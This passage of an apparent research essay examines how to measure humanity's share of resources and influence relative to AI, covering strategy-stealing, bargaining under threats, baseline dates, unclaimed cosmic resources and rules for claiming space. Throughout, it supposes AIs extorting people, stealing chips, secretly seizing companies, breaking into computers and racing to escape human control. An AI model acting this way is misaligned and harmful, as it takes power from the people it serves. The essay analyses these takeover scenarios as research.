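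The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy isn't convinced that this is a real problem. Kosoy argues that the solution seems ugly partly because we care about other people, though our utilities should already include that concern, and partly because imagining the threats feels like tearing up all our existing agreements. This reply is stronger if the aim is to measure influence, because a party that can extort half the world does have a lot of it, and a measure that ignored this would forecast poorly. If the aim is instead to choose a rule for AIs to follow, Diffractor's objection is stronger, because the rule would affect how many threats they made.

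Choosing a different formula alone doesn't solve the problem. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a well-known alternative to Nash's, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. In Christiano's example, it also gives each side 50 units, because the fallback is the same.

One remedy is to define the fallback as what each side would have if nobody made threats, which brings people back to 99 units. All parties would have to accept this definition, but a party that gains from threats has little reason to. Forethought doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would necessarily be stable or acceptable to everyone. It also warns that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

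People could also commit to refusing threats often enough that the AI gains nothing by making them. If the AI has one unit and demands 50, they could accept with a probability just under 2%. The AI can then expect slightly less than one unit from the threat, so it does better by keeping the unit it has. This works well against an AI that knows about the policy and believes it. Against an AI that doesn't, people would face a 98% chance of having everything destroyed. Destroying everything would be inefficient, so no weights on human and AI values would describe that outcome.

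Making the threat harder to carry out is safer. Suppose people can ensure that an attempt to destroy everything would succeed only 10% of the time, and that both sides would keep what they have if it fails. Without a deal, people can expect 89.1 units and the AI 0.9. Nash's solution divides the remaining ten units equally, so people get 94.1 and the AI gets 5.9, still almost six times what it started with.

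## The date from which the share is counted

Any claim that humanity kept its share compares two dates, and people often leave the earlier one unstated, though the choice of date can change the result. Suppose an AI steals one unit of resources from people and a year later uses a threat to turn it into almost six. It has gained almost five units since the day before the threat, but almost six since before the theft.

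The table applies six possible baselines to an invented world in which people hold 57% of all resources in year 50.

| Baseline | Humanity's share at the baseline | How much of it people still have in year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI acted on its own (year 0) | 100% | 57% |
| Today (year 10) | 95% | 60% |
| Just before the first loss that people can't reverse (year 15) | 90% | 63% |
| When AI can replace most human work (year 40) | 60% | 95% |
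| The previous year, with a new baseline every year | 57.5% | 99% |
| What people would have had in year 50 without AI | 100% | 57% |

One observer could correctly report that people have lost 43% of their share, and another that they have lost 1%, if the two count from different dates.

### Before AI, or today

The strictest baseline is the time before any AI acted on its own. People owned all the wealth and chips then, so anything an AI holds later counts as lost, even if the AI earned it by inventing a vaccine. Earlier losses by one group of people to another don't count.

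The date is hard to set because it depends on what counts as a program acting on its own. Programs have traded stocks without human approval for decades, whereas the AI agents that METR described in August 2026 broke into another company's computers. The choice between these doesn't matter for legal title, since people held 100% of it both times. But people have never had complete control over events, so the date can affect the result when control is measured. Suppose their control was 30% in 1900, rose to 50% by 2020 as medicine and technology improved, and then fell to 35% as AIs took over many decisions. People would have more control than in 1900 but 30% less than in 2020.

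Counting from today is more practical, because statisticians can measure today's wealth and chips but have to guess at many earlier figures. But it misses any loss that has already happened. An AI that secretly took over a company last year would be treated as having held it from the start. The starting point also depends on when someone does the counting, so a person who reads Christiano's 2019 essay in 2026 and starts from the current share leaves out seven years of possible losses.

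### What the copying argument needs

The argument about 99 groups depends only on the share people have when competition begins. In Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, the guarantee depends on how many players a coalition has when everyone chooses an action, and the model has no earlier period in which the coalition could have lost members. Christiano likewise supposes that an AI controls 1% of the world's resources, without saying how it got them.

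Suppose people lose half of all resources before they learn to copy what AIs do, then copy perfectly and keep the other half forever. If their starting share is measured when they begin copying, it equals their final share, and the strategy-stealing assumption has held even though they lost half of all resources before then.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts counting earlier, when humanity has all the power. Copying an AI's strategy can stop the AI from building on people's first mistake, but it can't undo the mistake. The essay accepts that losing half the power by accident would halve what humanity could achieve, but doesn't consider this an existential catastrophe. If value is proportional to humanity's share of power, that loss would be fifty times as bad as losing the 1% in Christiano's example.

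Christiano has also used the earlier starting point. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* quotes his remark that humans used to be "the sole superpower" and are worse off as a class once they introduce a competitor, because they might eventually come into conflict with it. He compares this to China's rise, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. The baseline should be 100% when asking how much people lost through AI's arrival, but 99% is enough when asking only whether they would lose more afterwards.

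### Dates that depend on what AI can do

Until AI can replace most human work, people can put pressure on companies and governments by refusing to work, so they have a good chance of recovering what they lose. This is a reason to start counting only when AI reaches that point. But a count from that date leaves out everything AIs acquired before then, which in the invented world was 40% of all resources.

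The date also depends on which kinds of work matter. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a stricter milestone, self-sufficient AI. This means AI systems with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing even if every human died. AIs might be able to do most office work years before robots could run a mine. If people's share fell from 80% to 60% between these two dates and then stayed constant, they would have lost a quarter of it counting from the earlier date and none counting from the later one.

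Another option is to start counting just before people first lose something they can't take back. This leaves out temporary changes. If an AI controls 60% of the world's wealth for ten years and then returns it all, that doesn't count as a permanent loss, although people may have missed opportunities in the meantime.

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues for a related date, the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. It could come years before an AI has political control, when people might still own everything and run every government. For example, businesses might be making so much money from fairly weak AIs that nobody could slow down development or keep AIs out of powerful positions. Or persuasion tools might have made politics so tribal that governments could no longer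 take the risk seriously.

The first irreversible loss can come long before the point of no return, and can be much smaller. People who lose 10% of their influence for good but keep the other 90% never reach a point of no return. Kokotajlo acknowledges that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. If so, there may be no particular day to choose. Even if there is one, people might recognise it only afterwards, so it would be a poor choice for a treaty or an early warning system.

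### A baseline that moves

A rolling baseline compares each year with the year before. Suppose people lose 1% of their remaining share every year. They keep 99% in each annual comparison, but after a century they have 0.99^100, or 36.6%, of what they started with. In percentage points, the yearly loss even shrinks, from 1 in the first year to 0.37 in the hundredth. A law that required action whenever people lost more than 2% in a year would never apply.

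Resetting the baseline less often makes the decline easier to see. With the same yearly losses, people lose 9.6% over a decade and 22% over 25 years.

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem in 1995 and called it shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so they noticed only the decline since then. A fishery could lose most of its fish over a century without any generation seeing more than a moderate fall.

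Evidence from many countries suggests that the pattern is common. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages perceived the environment. Of the 64 results with a clear direction, 55 showed that older people had higher baselines, meaning that they expected nature to be in better condition or had noticed more decline. For depleted resources such as fish, 22 of 23 results showed this. In Italy, the youngest fishers thought that fewer seabed species had declined than the oldest did, a difference of over 80%.

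The review is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is. Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result, regardless of its size or statistical significance, and they suspect some fisheries studies that found no difference were never published. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was.

AI might change society within years instead of generations, so most adults would remember what came before. That should make forgetting less of a problem than it is when people judge the decline of fish stocks. But people who grow up asking an AI to make most of their decisions might see nothing unusual about it, and they would eventually choose the baseline.

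Even good records don't determine which year to use as the baseline. *Marine constraints as philosophical opportunities* points out that coral reefs have always changed, with or without people, so what a reef used to look like depends on how far back one goes. Choosing a baseline involves judging which state is normal or desirable. For humanity's share, a fixed baseline would show how much had been lost in total, and yearly figures could show whether the loss was speeding up.

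### The path without AI

We could also compare people's position with what it would have been at the same time if nobody had developed AI. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in the blog *Overcoming Bias* that, to appreciate a future with AI, we should imagine one in which people somehow permanently prevent any AI that might take control.

Comparing with a world without AI adds little if we are dividing wealth between people and AIs, because people would have had 100% in that world. The comparison makes more difference if we are measuring the weight of today's human values. In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Hanson's view that human values have changed dramatically over time, mainly because of competition, chance, and economic and technological change, with rational reflection playing little part. Even without AI,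 people ten generations from now might have values very different from ours.

Suppose today's values would keep 40% of their weight after ten generations without AI, but only 30% with it. With AI, they would lose 70 percentage points compared with today but only 10 compared with the path without AI, because the other 60 would have been lost anyway.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson may overestimate how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by our values if they had time to reflect. Carlsmith also argues that if human values really would drift until the future was worthless to us, we would have a reason to influence that drift too, since something isn't acceptable just because it would have happened anyway.

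Nobody can observe this baseline, and Carlsmith notes that "futures without AI" isn't an especially clear category. It might mean a world without any software that learns, or one with medical AI but no systems capable of taking power. People in either world might colonise other planets or destroy themselves in a nuclear war.

The speed of change also affects the measurement. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* includes the argument that values would keep drifting even with aligned AI, and that AI would just make the future arrive much faster. Suppose the weight of today's values would halve every century without AI, and AI makes change ten times as fast. After ten years, today's values would have 50% of the weight with AI and 93% without it, so AI would have reduced their weight by 43 percentage points. But their weight would also fall to 50% after a century without AI, so AI causes no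 loss if the comparison is made after the same amount of change.

The path without AI is, in principle, the right comparison for working out what AI caused. But it can mislead someone who wants to know whether people still have enough influence, because almost any loss would look small next to a catastrophe on that imagined path.

### The 1990 baseline in climate agreements

Governments have argued for decades about a similar choice, the year against which to measure cuts in emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in 1997, set most rich countries' targets relative to their 1990 emissions. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 level. Its emissions had already fallen by about a third after the Soviet economy collapsed, so it could keep this promise without doing anything and have allowances left to sell. Poland and Hungary, whose emissions had started falling earlier, got baselines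 from the 1980s. In 2015, the United States instead promised a cut of at least 26% from its 2005 level. Since it had emitted about 15% more in 2005 than in 1990, this was a cut of about 15% from 1990.

Parties to an agreement about AI would have the same incentive to choose a year that favors them. A company whose AIs had already acquired a lot of influence would prefer a late baseline. If everyone knew the date in advance, they would also have a reason to take as much as they could before it, as they might before a division of space.

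A baseline can also turn past behaviour into a future entitlement, which critics of climate policy call grandfathering. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and one emits 90 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year while the other emits 10. If a treaty requires both to halve their emissions, the first can still emit nine times as much as the second because it emitted more before the treaty. Similarly, if an AI stole a tenth of the world's chips and a treaty then guaranteed everyone's existing share, the AI would keep what it had stolen.

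The objection to grandfathering applies to people too. The fact that people had 99% of all resources in some year doesn't by itself explain why they should always have 99%. They need a further reason, such as that they acquired the resources fairly or that their lives would go badly without them.

Developing countries have often argued for counting emissions since industrialisation began, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time. A common reply is that early emitters didn't know about the harm and that people alive today didn't cause it. That matters for assigning blame, but a tonne emitted in 1900 caused the same warming whatever its emitter knew. Similarly, people who lose control of a company to an AI through an honest mistake have still lost it.

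But past losses of influence don't always accumulate as emissions do. If people take the company back, along with everything the AI gained from it, no loss remains to count. An early baseline matters only to the extent that early losses still affect current shares of influence.

### Nozick on how holdings arise

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to judging holdings by who has how much at any one time. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that a holding is just if it has the right history. The owner must have fairly acquired it when nobody owned it, received it through a fair transfer from someone entitled to it, or got it as compensation for an earlier wrong. In an example from Essential Scholars (2023), Smith steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones. Jones isn't entitled to the car, despite not having stolen it.

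The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the objection with three ways of dividing income among three people: 12, 10 and 9; 4, 22 and 13; or 20, 8 and 8. The first division is the most equal, and the second has the largest total. Suppose the first person does slave-like work one week a month in the first division, is a slave in the second, and is free only in the third. We can't tell from the numbers alone which division is just.

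A figure for humanity's share leaves out how the share changed in the same way. Suppose people's share of wealth has fallen from 100% to 70%. AIs might have stolen the other 30%, earned it as wages, or received it as gifts. On Nozick's view, only the theft would be unjust.

Fair exchanges can change any distribution of wealth. In Nozick's best-known example, a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. If the original distribution was just, whatever it was, and everyone paid willingly, it's hard to see how the new one could be unjust. Keeping the original distribution would require the government to keep interfering with what people do with their own money. Likewise, people could keep 99% of all wealth forever only if something stopped them from selling too much to AIs.

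This argument counts against maintaining a fixed share, but not against starting with one. *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* (Mack 2022) reports Hillel Steiner's observation that Nozick's arguments don't challenge a one-time initial assignment of holdings. A treaty could therefore give people a 99% share on a particular date and let later trades change that share.

Correcting past injustice is harder, because it requires knowing what holdings would have arisen if everyone had acted justly. Suppose an AI steals a $100 chip and uses it to earn $900. Restoring what would have happened means handing over $1,000 if the owner would have earned the same amount, but perhaps only $100 if the owner would have left the chip in a drawer. As with the path without AI, nobody can observe what the owner would have done.

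Injustices may also matter less as time passes. Mack recalls Nozick saying that he would like an account of their "half-lives". If a claim to stolen property had a half-life of 50 years, for example, a theft of 10% of the world's wealth would support a claim to 5% after 50 years and 2.5% after a century. That would be a compromise between a fixed baseline, which preserves the claim in full, and a yearly one, under which it disappears almost at once.

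Nozick's theory works less well for political power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a state whose founders seized power through murder and plunder but later began protecting everyone's rights. Its legitimacy seems to depend mainly on how it behaves now. Similarly, if an AI seized an electricity grid and later gave people back full control, they would have regained their influence over the grid, although the seizure would still matter for deciding whether to trust the AI.

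### What people gave away willingly

Nozick's theory is about who is entitled to what, whereas humanity's share is meant to help predict who will shape the future. An AI that bought a tenth of the world's chips at a fair price can do as much with them as one that stole them. Forecasters therefore have to count willing transfers, including the gifts to unaligned AIs that worry Christiano, as reductions in humanity's share.

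Whether people should regret the reduction is a separate question that depends partly on what they knew. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a rolling pin that accidentally rolls downhill into a neighbour's kitchen, where the neighbour mistakes it for one of his own. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that most of us would still deny that the neighbour owns it, because a transfer seems to require an informed and voluntary exchange. Much of people's influence might move to AIs in the same way. An official might accept an AI's recommendations a little more often each year, until nobody checks them, without anyone having stolen the power to decide or chosen to give it up.

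A transfer can also be deliberate but not free. Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* describes a game between A and B that at most one can win. A values its own win at 3, a win for B at 2, and a loss for both at 0. B values its own win at 3 and any other outcome at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B has the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

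B would press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is better for B than 50%. So passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, and pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Nobody presses the button, and someone reading a record of the game would see only that A chose to let B win. But if B had no button, passing would be worth 2.5 to A, and A wouldn't surrender. A good test of whether people gave something up freely is whether they would have done so if the other side couldn't have harmed them.

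Even free and informed sales can affect people who didn't take part. Chamberlain's fans don't endanger anyone by making him rich. But if millions of people each sell a little computing power to an unaligned AI, even at a fair price, together they may give it enough to threaten everyone, including people who sold nothing. Nozick's view lets people do what they like with their property only if they don't wrongly harm others, so it wouldn't necessarily protect these sales.

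Some people want to hand over most of humanity's influence. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that we should aim for a kind of handoff to AIs, preferably ones that think deeply about ethics and act on their conclusions, even if those differ greatly from current practice. It also warns against amoral, profit-maximising AIs taking control of most resources. In either case, humanity's share could fall from 100% to nearly zero.

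## How unclaimed resources enter the total

A baseline needs a total as well as a date. Nobody owns most of the universe yet, so anyone measuring humanity's share has to decide how to treat unclaimed resources in that total.

### How much is still within reach

Astronomers can see much further than anyone could ever travel. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that this light can reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. The observable universe extends 46.4 billion light years in every direction, so the reachable region is less than 5% of its volume. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a photograph of very distant galaxies, are already out of reach (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*,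 2025).

Ord estimates that the reachable region contains about 20 billion galaxies. It loses about three of them a year, or one part in five billion of its volume. In roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, will remain within reach.

The stars in the region together give off about 4 × 10^46 watts, about 2 × 10^33 times the 21 trillion watts that people use now. Measured by power, people therefore hold about five parts in 10^34 of everything within reach.

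These are upper limits, because no spacecraft can travel at the speed of light. At a steady tenth of that speed, a probe could get only a tenth as far and reach a thousandth as much matter. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies, and Ord thinks both may be impossible to use.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that probes could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies if launched at 99% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 116 million at 50%. Ord's method gives about 2.5 billion galaxies at half the speed of light. The two estimates at that speed differ mostly because Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast the whole way and slow down as space expands, while Ord's regain their speed at stops along the route. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies.

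The reachable region might also be a different size. Ord assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. *A New Window on Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) reports that observations from a large galaxy survey and the cosmic microwave background disagree with this assumption by 3.1 sigma. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 500 tries. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) puts the disagreement in current data at 3.8 sigma, or about once in 7,000 tries. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma before announcing a discovery. The 2026 paper projects that another year of supernova observations could raise the figure to 5.9 sigma if the best estimates don't change.

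A moderate change in dark energy would still leave a finite number of galaxies within reach. But if the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, that number would have no limit, and any finite holding would be 0% of the total. Even if astronomers only doubled their estimate of what is reachable, people's share of the total would halve, although they had lost nothing.

### Four ways to count it

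Suppose people own 99 units, an AI owns 1, and 9,900 are unclaimed. Later, people and the AI own 5,000 each, leaving none unclaimed. An accountant could leave the unclaimed units out of the starting total, credit them all to people as the only possible claimants, divide them in proportion to what each side already owns, or list them separately as belonging to nobody.

The last column of the table shows a different ending, in which nobody settles anything and the AI seizes 49 of people's 99 units.

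| Treatment of unclaimed units | Humanity's share at the start | Each side ends with 5,000 | AI seizes 49 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| All credited to people | 99.99% | 50% | 99.5% |
| Credited in proportion | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Listed separately | 0.99% | 50% | 0.5% |

Suppose people start with 99 units of resources, an AI starts with 1, and 9,900 are unclaimed. If each side ends with 5,000, people's share of owned resources has fallen from 99% to 50%. Their share of all resources, owned or unclaimed, has risen from 0.99% to 50%. If the unclaimed units are counted as theirs at the start, their share has fallen from 99.99% to 50%. People's holdings have grown about fiftyfold, while the AI's have grown 5,000-fold.

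Leaving out the unclaimed units is practical because statisticians don't have to count galaxies. But people's share is then 50% in both endings, although they own 5,000 units in one and 50 in the other. The share alone doesn't show whether people were robbed or got much richer while an AI got richer faster.

All unclaimed resources could be credited to people because, before AI, nobody else on Earth could have claimed them. This suits the question of how much people lost when AI arrived. However, the resulting share barely responds to anything that happens on Earth. If the AI seized all 99 of people's units, people would still be credited with 99% of the total, even though they owned nothing and could not reach the unclaimed resources. People may also not be the only possible claimants. Bostrom (2003) notes in *Astronomical Waste* that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we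 can be that no alien civilisation will have settled part of it before we arrive.

Crediting the units in proportion gives the same percentages as leaving them out, but very different gains and losses. People start with a credit of 9,900 units, so they lose almost half if they end up with 5,000. Christiano uses the same method to go from the world's resources to the universe's. The method assumes that each side will settle space in proportion to what it owns now, which the copying argument was supposed to show.

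Listing the units separately assumes the least. It also shows that, if neither side took anything from the other, people claimed 4,901 of them and the AI claimed 4,999. But with this method a single percentage becomes useless at the real scale, because even an AI that captured a tenth of the Sun's output would have only about one part in 10^21 of everything within reach. Reporting three amounts (people's, the AI's and nobody's) is better than combining them into one share.

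### What delay costs

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano treats the total as nearly fixed because human decisions would change the timing of space settlement only by decades. Ord's figures support this. A 50-year delay would put about 150 galaxies out of reach, or one part in 100 million of the total. The loss would be about 0.02% for a delay of a million years, 2% for 100 million years, and 20% for a billion years.

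The loss is small as a proportion but large in absolute terms. Bostrom calculates that every second of delay in settling our own supercluster, a small part of the reachable region, loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, assuming that ten billion people could live around an average star. But Bostrom argues that even someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care more about safety than speed, because the delays we could realistically cause are short compared with the lifetimes of galaxies. Reducing the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At Ord's rate of loss, the break-even point is about 50 million years.

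Delay matters more to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, since they might die before they could benefit from settling space.

A delay that affects everyone equally also doesn't change anyone's share. In the example, if both sides waited a million years, about two of the 9,900 unclaimed units would move out of reach, and each side would end up with 4,999 units instead of 5,000.

If delay hardly changes the total, the main question is how the parties divide it. A comment under *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* argues that in a world where people have solved alignment, those who care mostly about long-run resources would be competing for a nearly fixed total, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. This is a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

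Competition might be another exception. In a talk about whether good values can survive competition, Carlsmith imagines "locusts", which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Rivals who wanted to use the galaxies for something would have to choose between wasting them too and falling behind.

### What arriving second costs

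Christiano's point about decades is about the total available to divide, not about a delay that affects only people. If an AI starts settling space 50 years before people do, the expansion of the universe still removes only one part in 100 million of the total, but the AI might take all the rest.

Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations show that present holdings might matter little in such a race. They imagine a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built from Mercury's material in about 31 years. About six hours of the swarm's entire energy output would be enough to launch probes at 80% of the speed of light to every galaxy they could reach. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that can copy itself using material at its destination.

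Suppose people control 99% of that output and an AI controls 1%. People need just over six hours to launch all their probes, and the AI needs about 25 days. If both start on the same day, people's probes leave first for nearly every galaxy and, at equal speeds, arrive first. If the AI starts a month earlier, it finishes before people launch anything. If the first to arrive keeps each galaxy, the AI's head start reduces people's share from almost everything to almost nothing, despite their 99 to 1 advantage in energy.

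The result depends on launches taking little energy. If each self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg consider a reasonable upper limit, the launches would take the swarm's whole output for 11,400 years. A party with 1% of the output would need over a million years, so people's larger holdings would matter far more than a month's lead. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. With ten times as much large dust between the galaxies, even leaving the Local Group would be difficult.

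A probe that leaves later can arrive first if it is faster. A probe that travels at 81% of the speed of light and leaves 50 years late will overtake one travelling at 80% after about 3,200 light years, while both are still in the Milky Way. For distant galaxies, a small improvement in speed matters more than a long head start. People who fell behind by a few decades could therefore still arrive first by building faster probes, unless the leader improved its own probes or stopped theirs from launching.

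A head start is harder to overcome within the solar system, because the leader can use the resources it captures to capture more. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers a country or company that launches solar collectors and uses their power to mine asteroids for more collectors. After four years, its collecting area has grown about 80-fold. If it first invested $500 million, a rival that started four years later would have to invest $40 billion to match it.

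One commenter on the post agrees that even a one-year gap would be decisive, and so expects rivals with the same technology to prevent one. Another doubts that one party could dominate permanently, because it is hard to send power across the Solar System and protect machines from radiation. The four-year example is therefore most worrying if only one party has the technology, or if that party can hide what it is doing.

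Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the Solar System's resources or over 90%. Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gives one country 90% of world output for a few years. Other countries could normally copy the technology and catch up, but they may never do so if the leader claims 90% of the Solar System first. The same would apply to an AI whose share of output happened to be highest when settlement began.

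Whether a party that arrives second loses everything also depends on how easily a settler can defend a galaxy. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space. Early claims will probably last if they do, but if attackers have the advantage, a party with more resources could take galaxies from whoever arrived first. The same commenter worries that a race to launch probes would disadvantage people who want to reflect. Christiano's groups can claim a galaxy before they know how to use it, but they do need to agree to launch.

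Fear of arriving second could start a race that nobody wants. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation might send "police probes" to most galaxies just to stop others from using them. *Space races* considers how to settle space fast enough to pre-empt competitors, including a rival part of the same civilisation. A galaxy guarded by a police probe is claimed even if nobody uses it, because the probe's owner decides who can use it.

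A group that arrives second may still get something, however. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a small group could head for the edge of the reachable region so fast that by the time anyone noticed its direction, nobody could catch it. This could help people who were losing to an AI keep some resources, but it could also help an AI with 1% of all resources escape from people who held the other 99%.

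### Crediting each side's chances

An accountant could allow for all this by crediting each side with the fraction of the unclaimed units it can expect to get. If people can expect a fraction *p*, their share in the example is

(99 + 9,900*p*) / 10,000

When *p* is 99%, the result is 99%, the same as crediting the units in proportion. If people own nothing and can't leave Earth, they no longer get credit for galaxies they will never reach. The formula gives people the same credit for a 50% chance of getting all the unclaimed units as for a guarantee of getting half, so it doesn't show how risky their position is.

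This is a sensible way to estimate people's influence at a given moment, but not a baseline for measuring how much they later lose. If a failed launch cuts *p* from 60% to 50%, people's share falls by about ten percentage points, just as a company's share price can fall on bad news before the company has lost any money. As a baseline, though, the starting share depends on the forecast, so two forecasters can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about how much people lost. In the example, people claimed 4,901 of the 9,900 units, or 49.5%. A forecaster who had expected exactly that would conclude that they kept their whole starting share, while one who had expected them to claim 90% would conclude that they lost about 40 percentage points.

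The problem is worse if people's prospects are poor. Suppose everyone correctly expects the AI to claim all 9,900 units. By this method, people's share is 0.99% at both the start and the end, so they have kept all of it even though the AI took nearly everything.

The copying argument was supposed to show that people's starting share predicts their final one. But if the starting share already includes a forecast that is right on average, then by definition the two shares differ only by luck, whether or not people can copy an AI's strategies. Using people's chances of claiming the unclaimed units before AI existed would avoid this circularity. But no one else on Earth could have claimed them then, so this would credit people with all of the unclaimed units, apart from the risks of extinction and alien rivals.

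People and an AI might also disagree about *p*. If each expects to claim 90% of the unclaimed units, their credits add up to 180% of those units.

A chance of claiming resources can be valuable before anyone knows who will claim them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals that would benefit everyone depend on shared uncertainty. If people and an AI each had an even chance of claiming everything, and each would rather be sure of half, both would gain by agreeing to an equal split. Once one side was clearly ahead, it would have little reason to agree, so it might be too late to make the deal by the time forecasters could estimate *p* accurately.

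## Rules for claiming space and the shares they would create

How much of the unclaimed universe people can expect to get depends partly on the rule of acquisition, which determines how something nobody owns becomes someone's property. Each rule implies a different share for humanity, so any baseline that credits people with unclaimed resources has to assume a particular rule.

Suppose 8 billion people hold 99% of existing wealth, and 80 billion copies of AI systems hold the other 1%. The table shows how much of the unclaimed resources people would get under different rules.

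| Rule | Humanity's share |
|---|---|
| First arrival, if people's probes get there first | Almost 100% |
| First arrival, if the AIs' probes get there first | Almost 0% |
| Equal claims for people only | 100% |
| Equal claims for people and AI copies | 9% |
| In proportion to existing wealth | 99% |
| Auction in which people spend 1% of their wealth and the AIs spend all of theirs | 50% |
| Ten equal stages in proportion to wealth, if people's share of wealth falls by 10 percentage points between stages | 54% |
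| Common ownership, if everyone votes and the AIs vote together | Whatever the AIs choose |

### How the rules work

A first-arrival rule favours whoever is ahead. *Space races* concludes that when two groups of the same species race for the universe and can see each other's preparations, the one with more resources completely pre-empts the other, so a group with 51% of the resources could get everything. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), the speakers discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether it could use this lead to lock rivals out of space. The rule would favour people as long as they controlled those rockets, but an AI that took over the launch sites would gain the same advantage.

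If space is divided per head, humanity's share depends on who counts as a head. If 80 billion AI copies each have the same claim as each of 8 billion people, people get 9%. If the AIs double their number the week before the count, people get less than 5%, and they can't have children fast enough to keep up. Officials could instead treat all copies of one AI as a single claimant, so if there were a thousand different AIs, people would get almost everything. But the officials would have to decide how much a copy must change before it becomes a new claimant, and their decision could move humanity's share from nearly 100% back to 9%.

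Dividing space by wealth would give each side the same share of space as it now has of wealth. The result of an auction would also depend on how much each side wants to buy. If people spend 1% of their wealth on galaxies and keep the rest for life on Earth, AIs with a hundredth as much wealth could buy just as many by spending all of it. People may be happy with this, but they would have given up half the galaxies to live slightly more comfortably now.

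Common ownership gives nobody a separate share. The owners decide together how to use everything, so each owner's influence depends on how they decide. Someone who owns 9% of the galaxies can use them without anyone's permission, but a group with 9% of the votes can lose every vote. A veto would let people block the AIs' plans but not carry out their own.

Division in stages makes it possible to correct mistakes. It helps people if their position worsens early and later recovers, but hurts them if their position keeps getting worse, as in the table. Dividing everything at the start would have given them a 99% share.

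### What space law allows

The main source of space law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined. It prohibits countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Countries may explore and use space freely, but they must authorise and supervise what their companies do there. Most space lawyers think the ban also covers private claims to land, since a company can't have legal title unless a government recognises it.

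The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further by making the Moon and the rest of the solar system beyond Earth the "common heritage of mankind". Nobody may own resources that are still in the ground, and members must set up an international system to share the benefits fairly once mining becomes feasible. But fewer than 20 countries belong to the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China aren't among them.

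Several countries let companies own the resources they extract in space. The United States passed such a law in 2015, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later did the same. The United States and seven partners adopted the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles, in 2020. More than 50 countries have now signed them. Under the accords, extracting resources doesn't in itself count as national appropriation. Supporters of this view often compare extraction to fishing, because a crew can own its catch without owning the sea.

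The comparison with fishing works less well when mining uses up much of a planet, as building Armstrong and Sandberg's solar collectors would do to Mercury. On the fishing view, a company could own all that material without ever owning any part of the planet. For anyone with enough mining equipment, this rule would be close to one that grants ownership to whoever arrives first.

A company can also occupy space without owning it. *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers* (Gough, 2026) describes astronomers' dismay at the approval of SpaceX's plan for another million satellites in low Earth orbit, which would form an AI system called Starmind. SpaceX wouldn't own the orbits, but everyone else would have to steer around its satellites.

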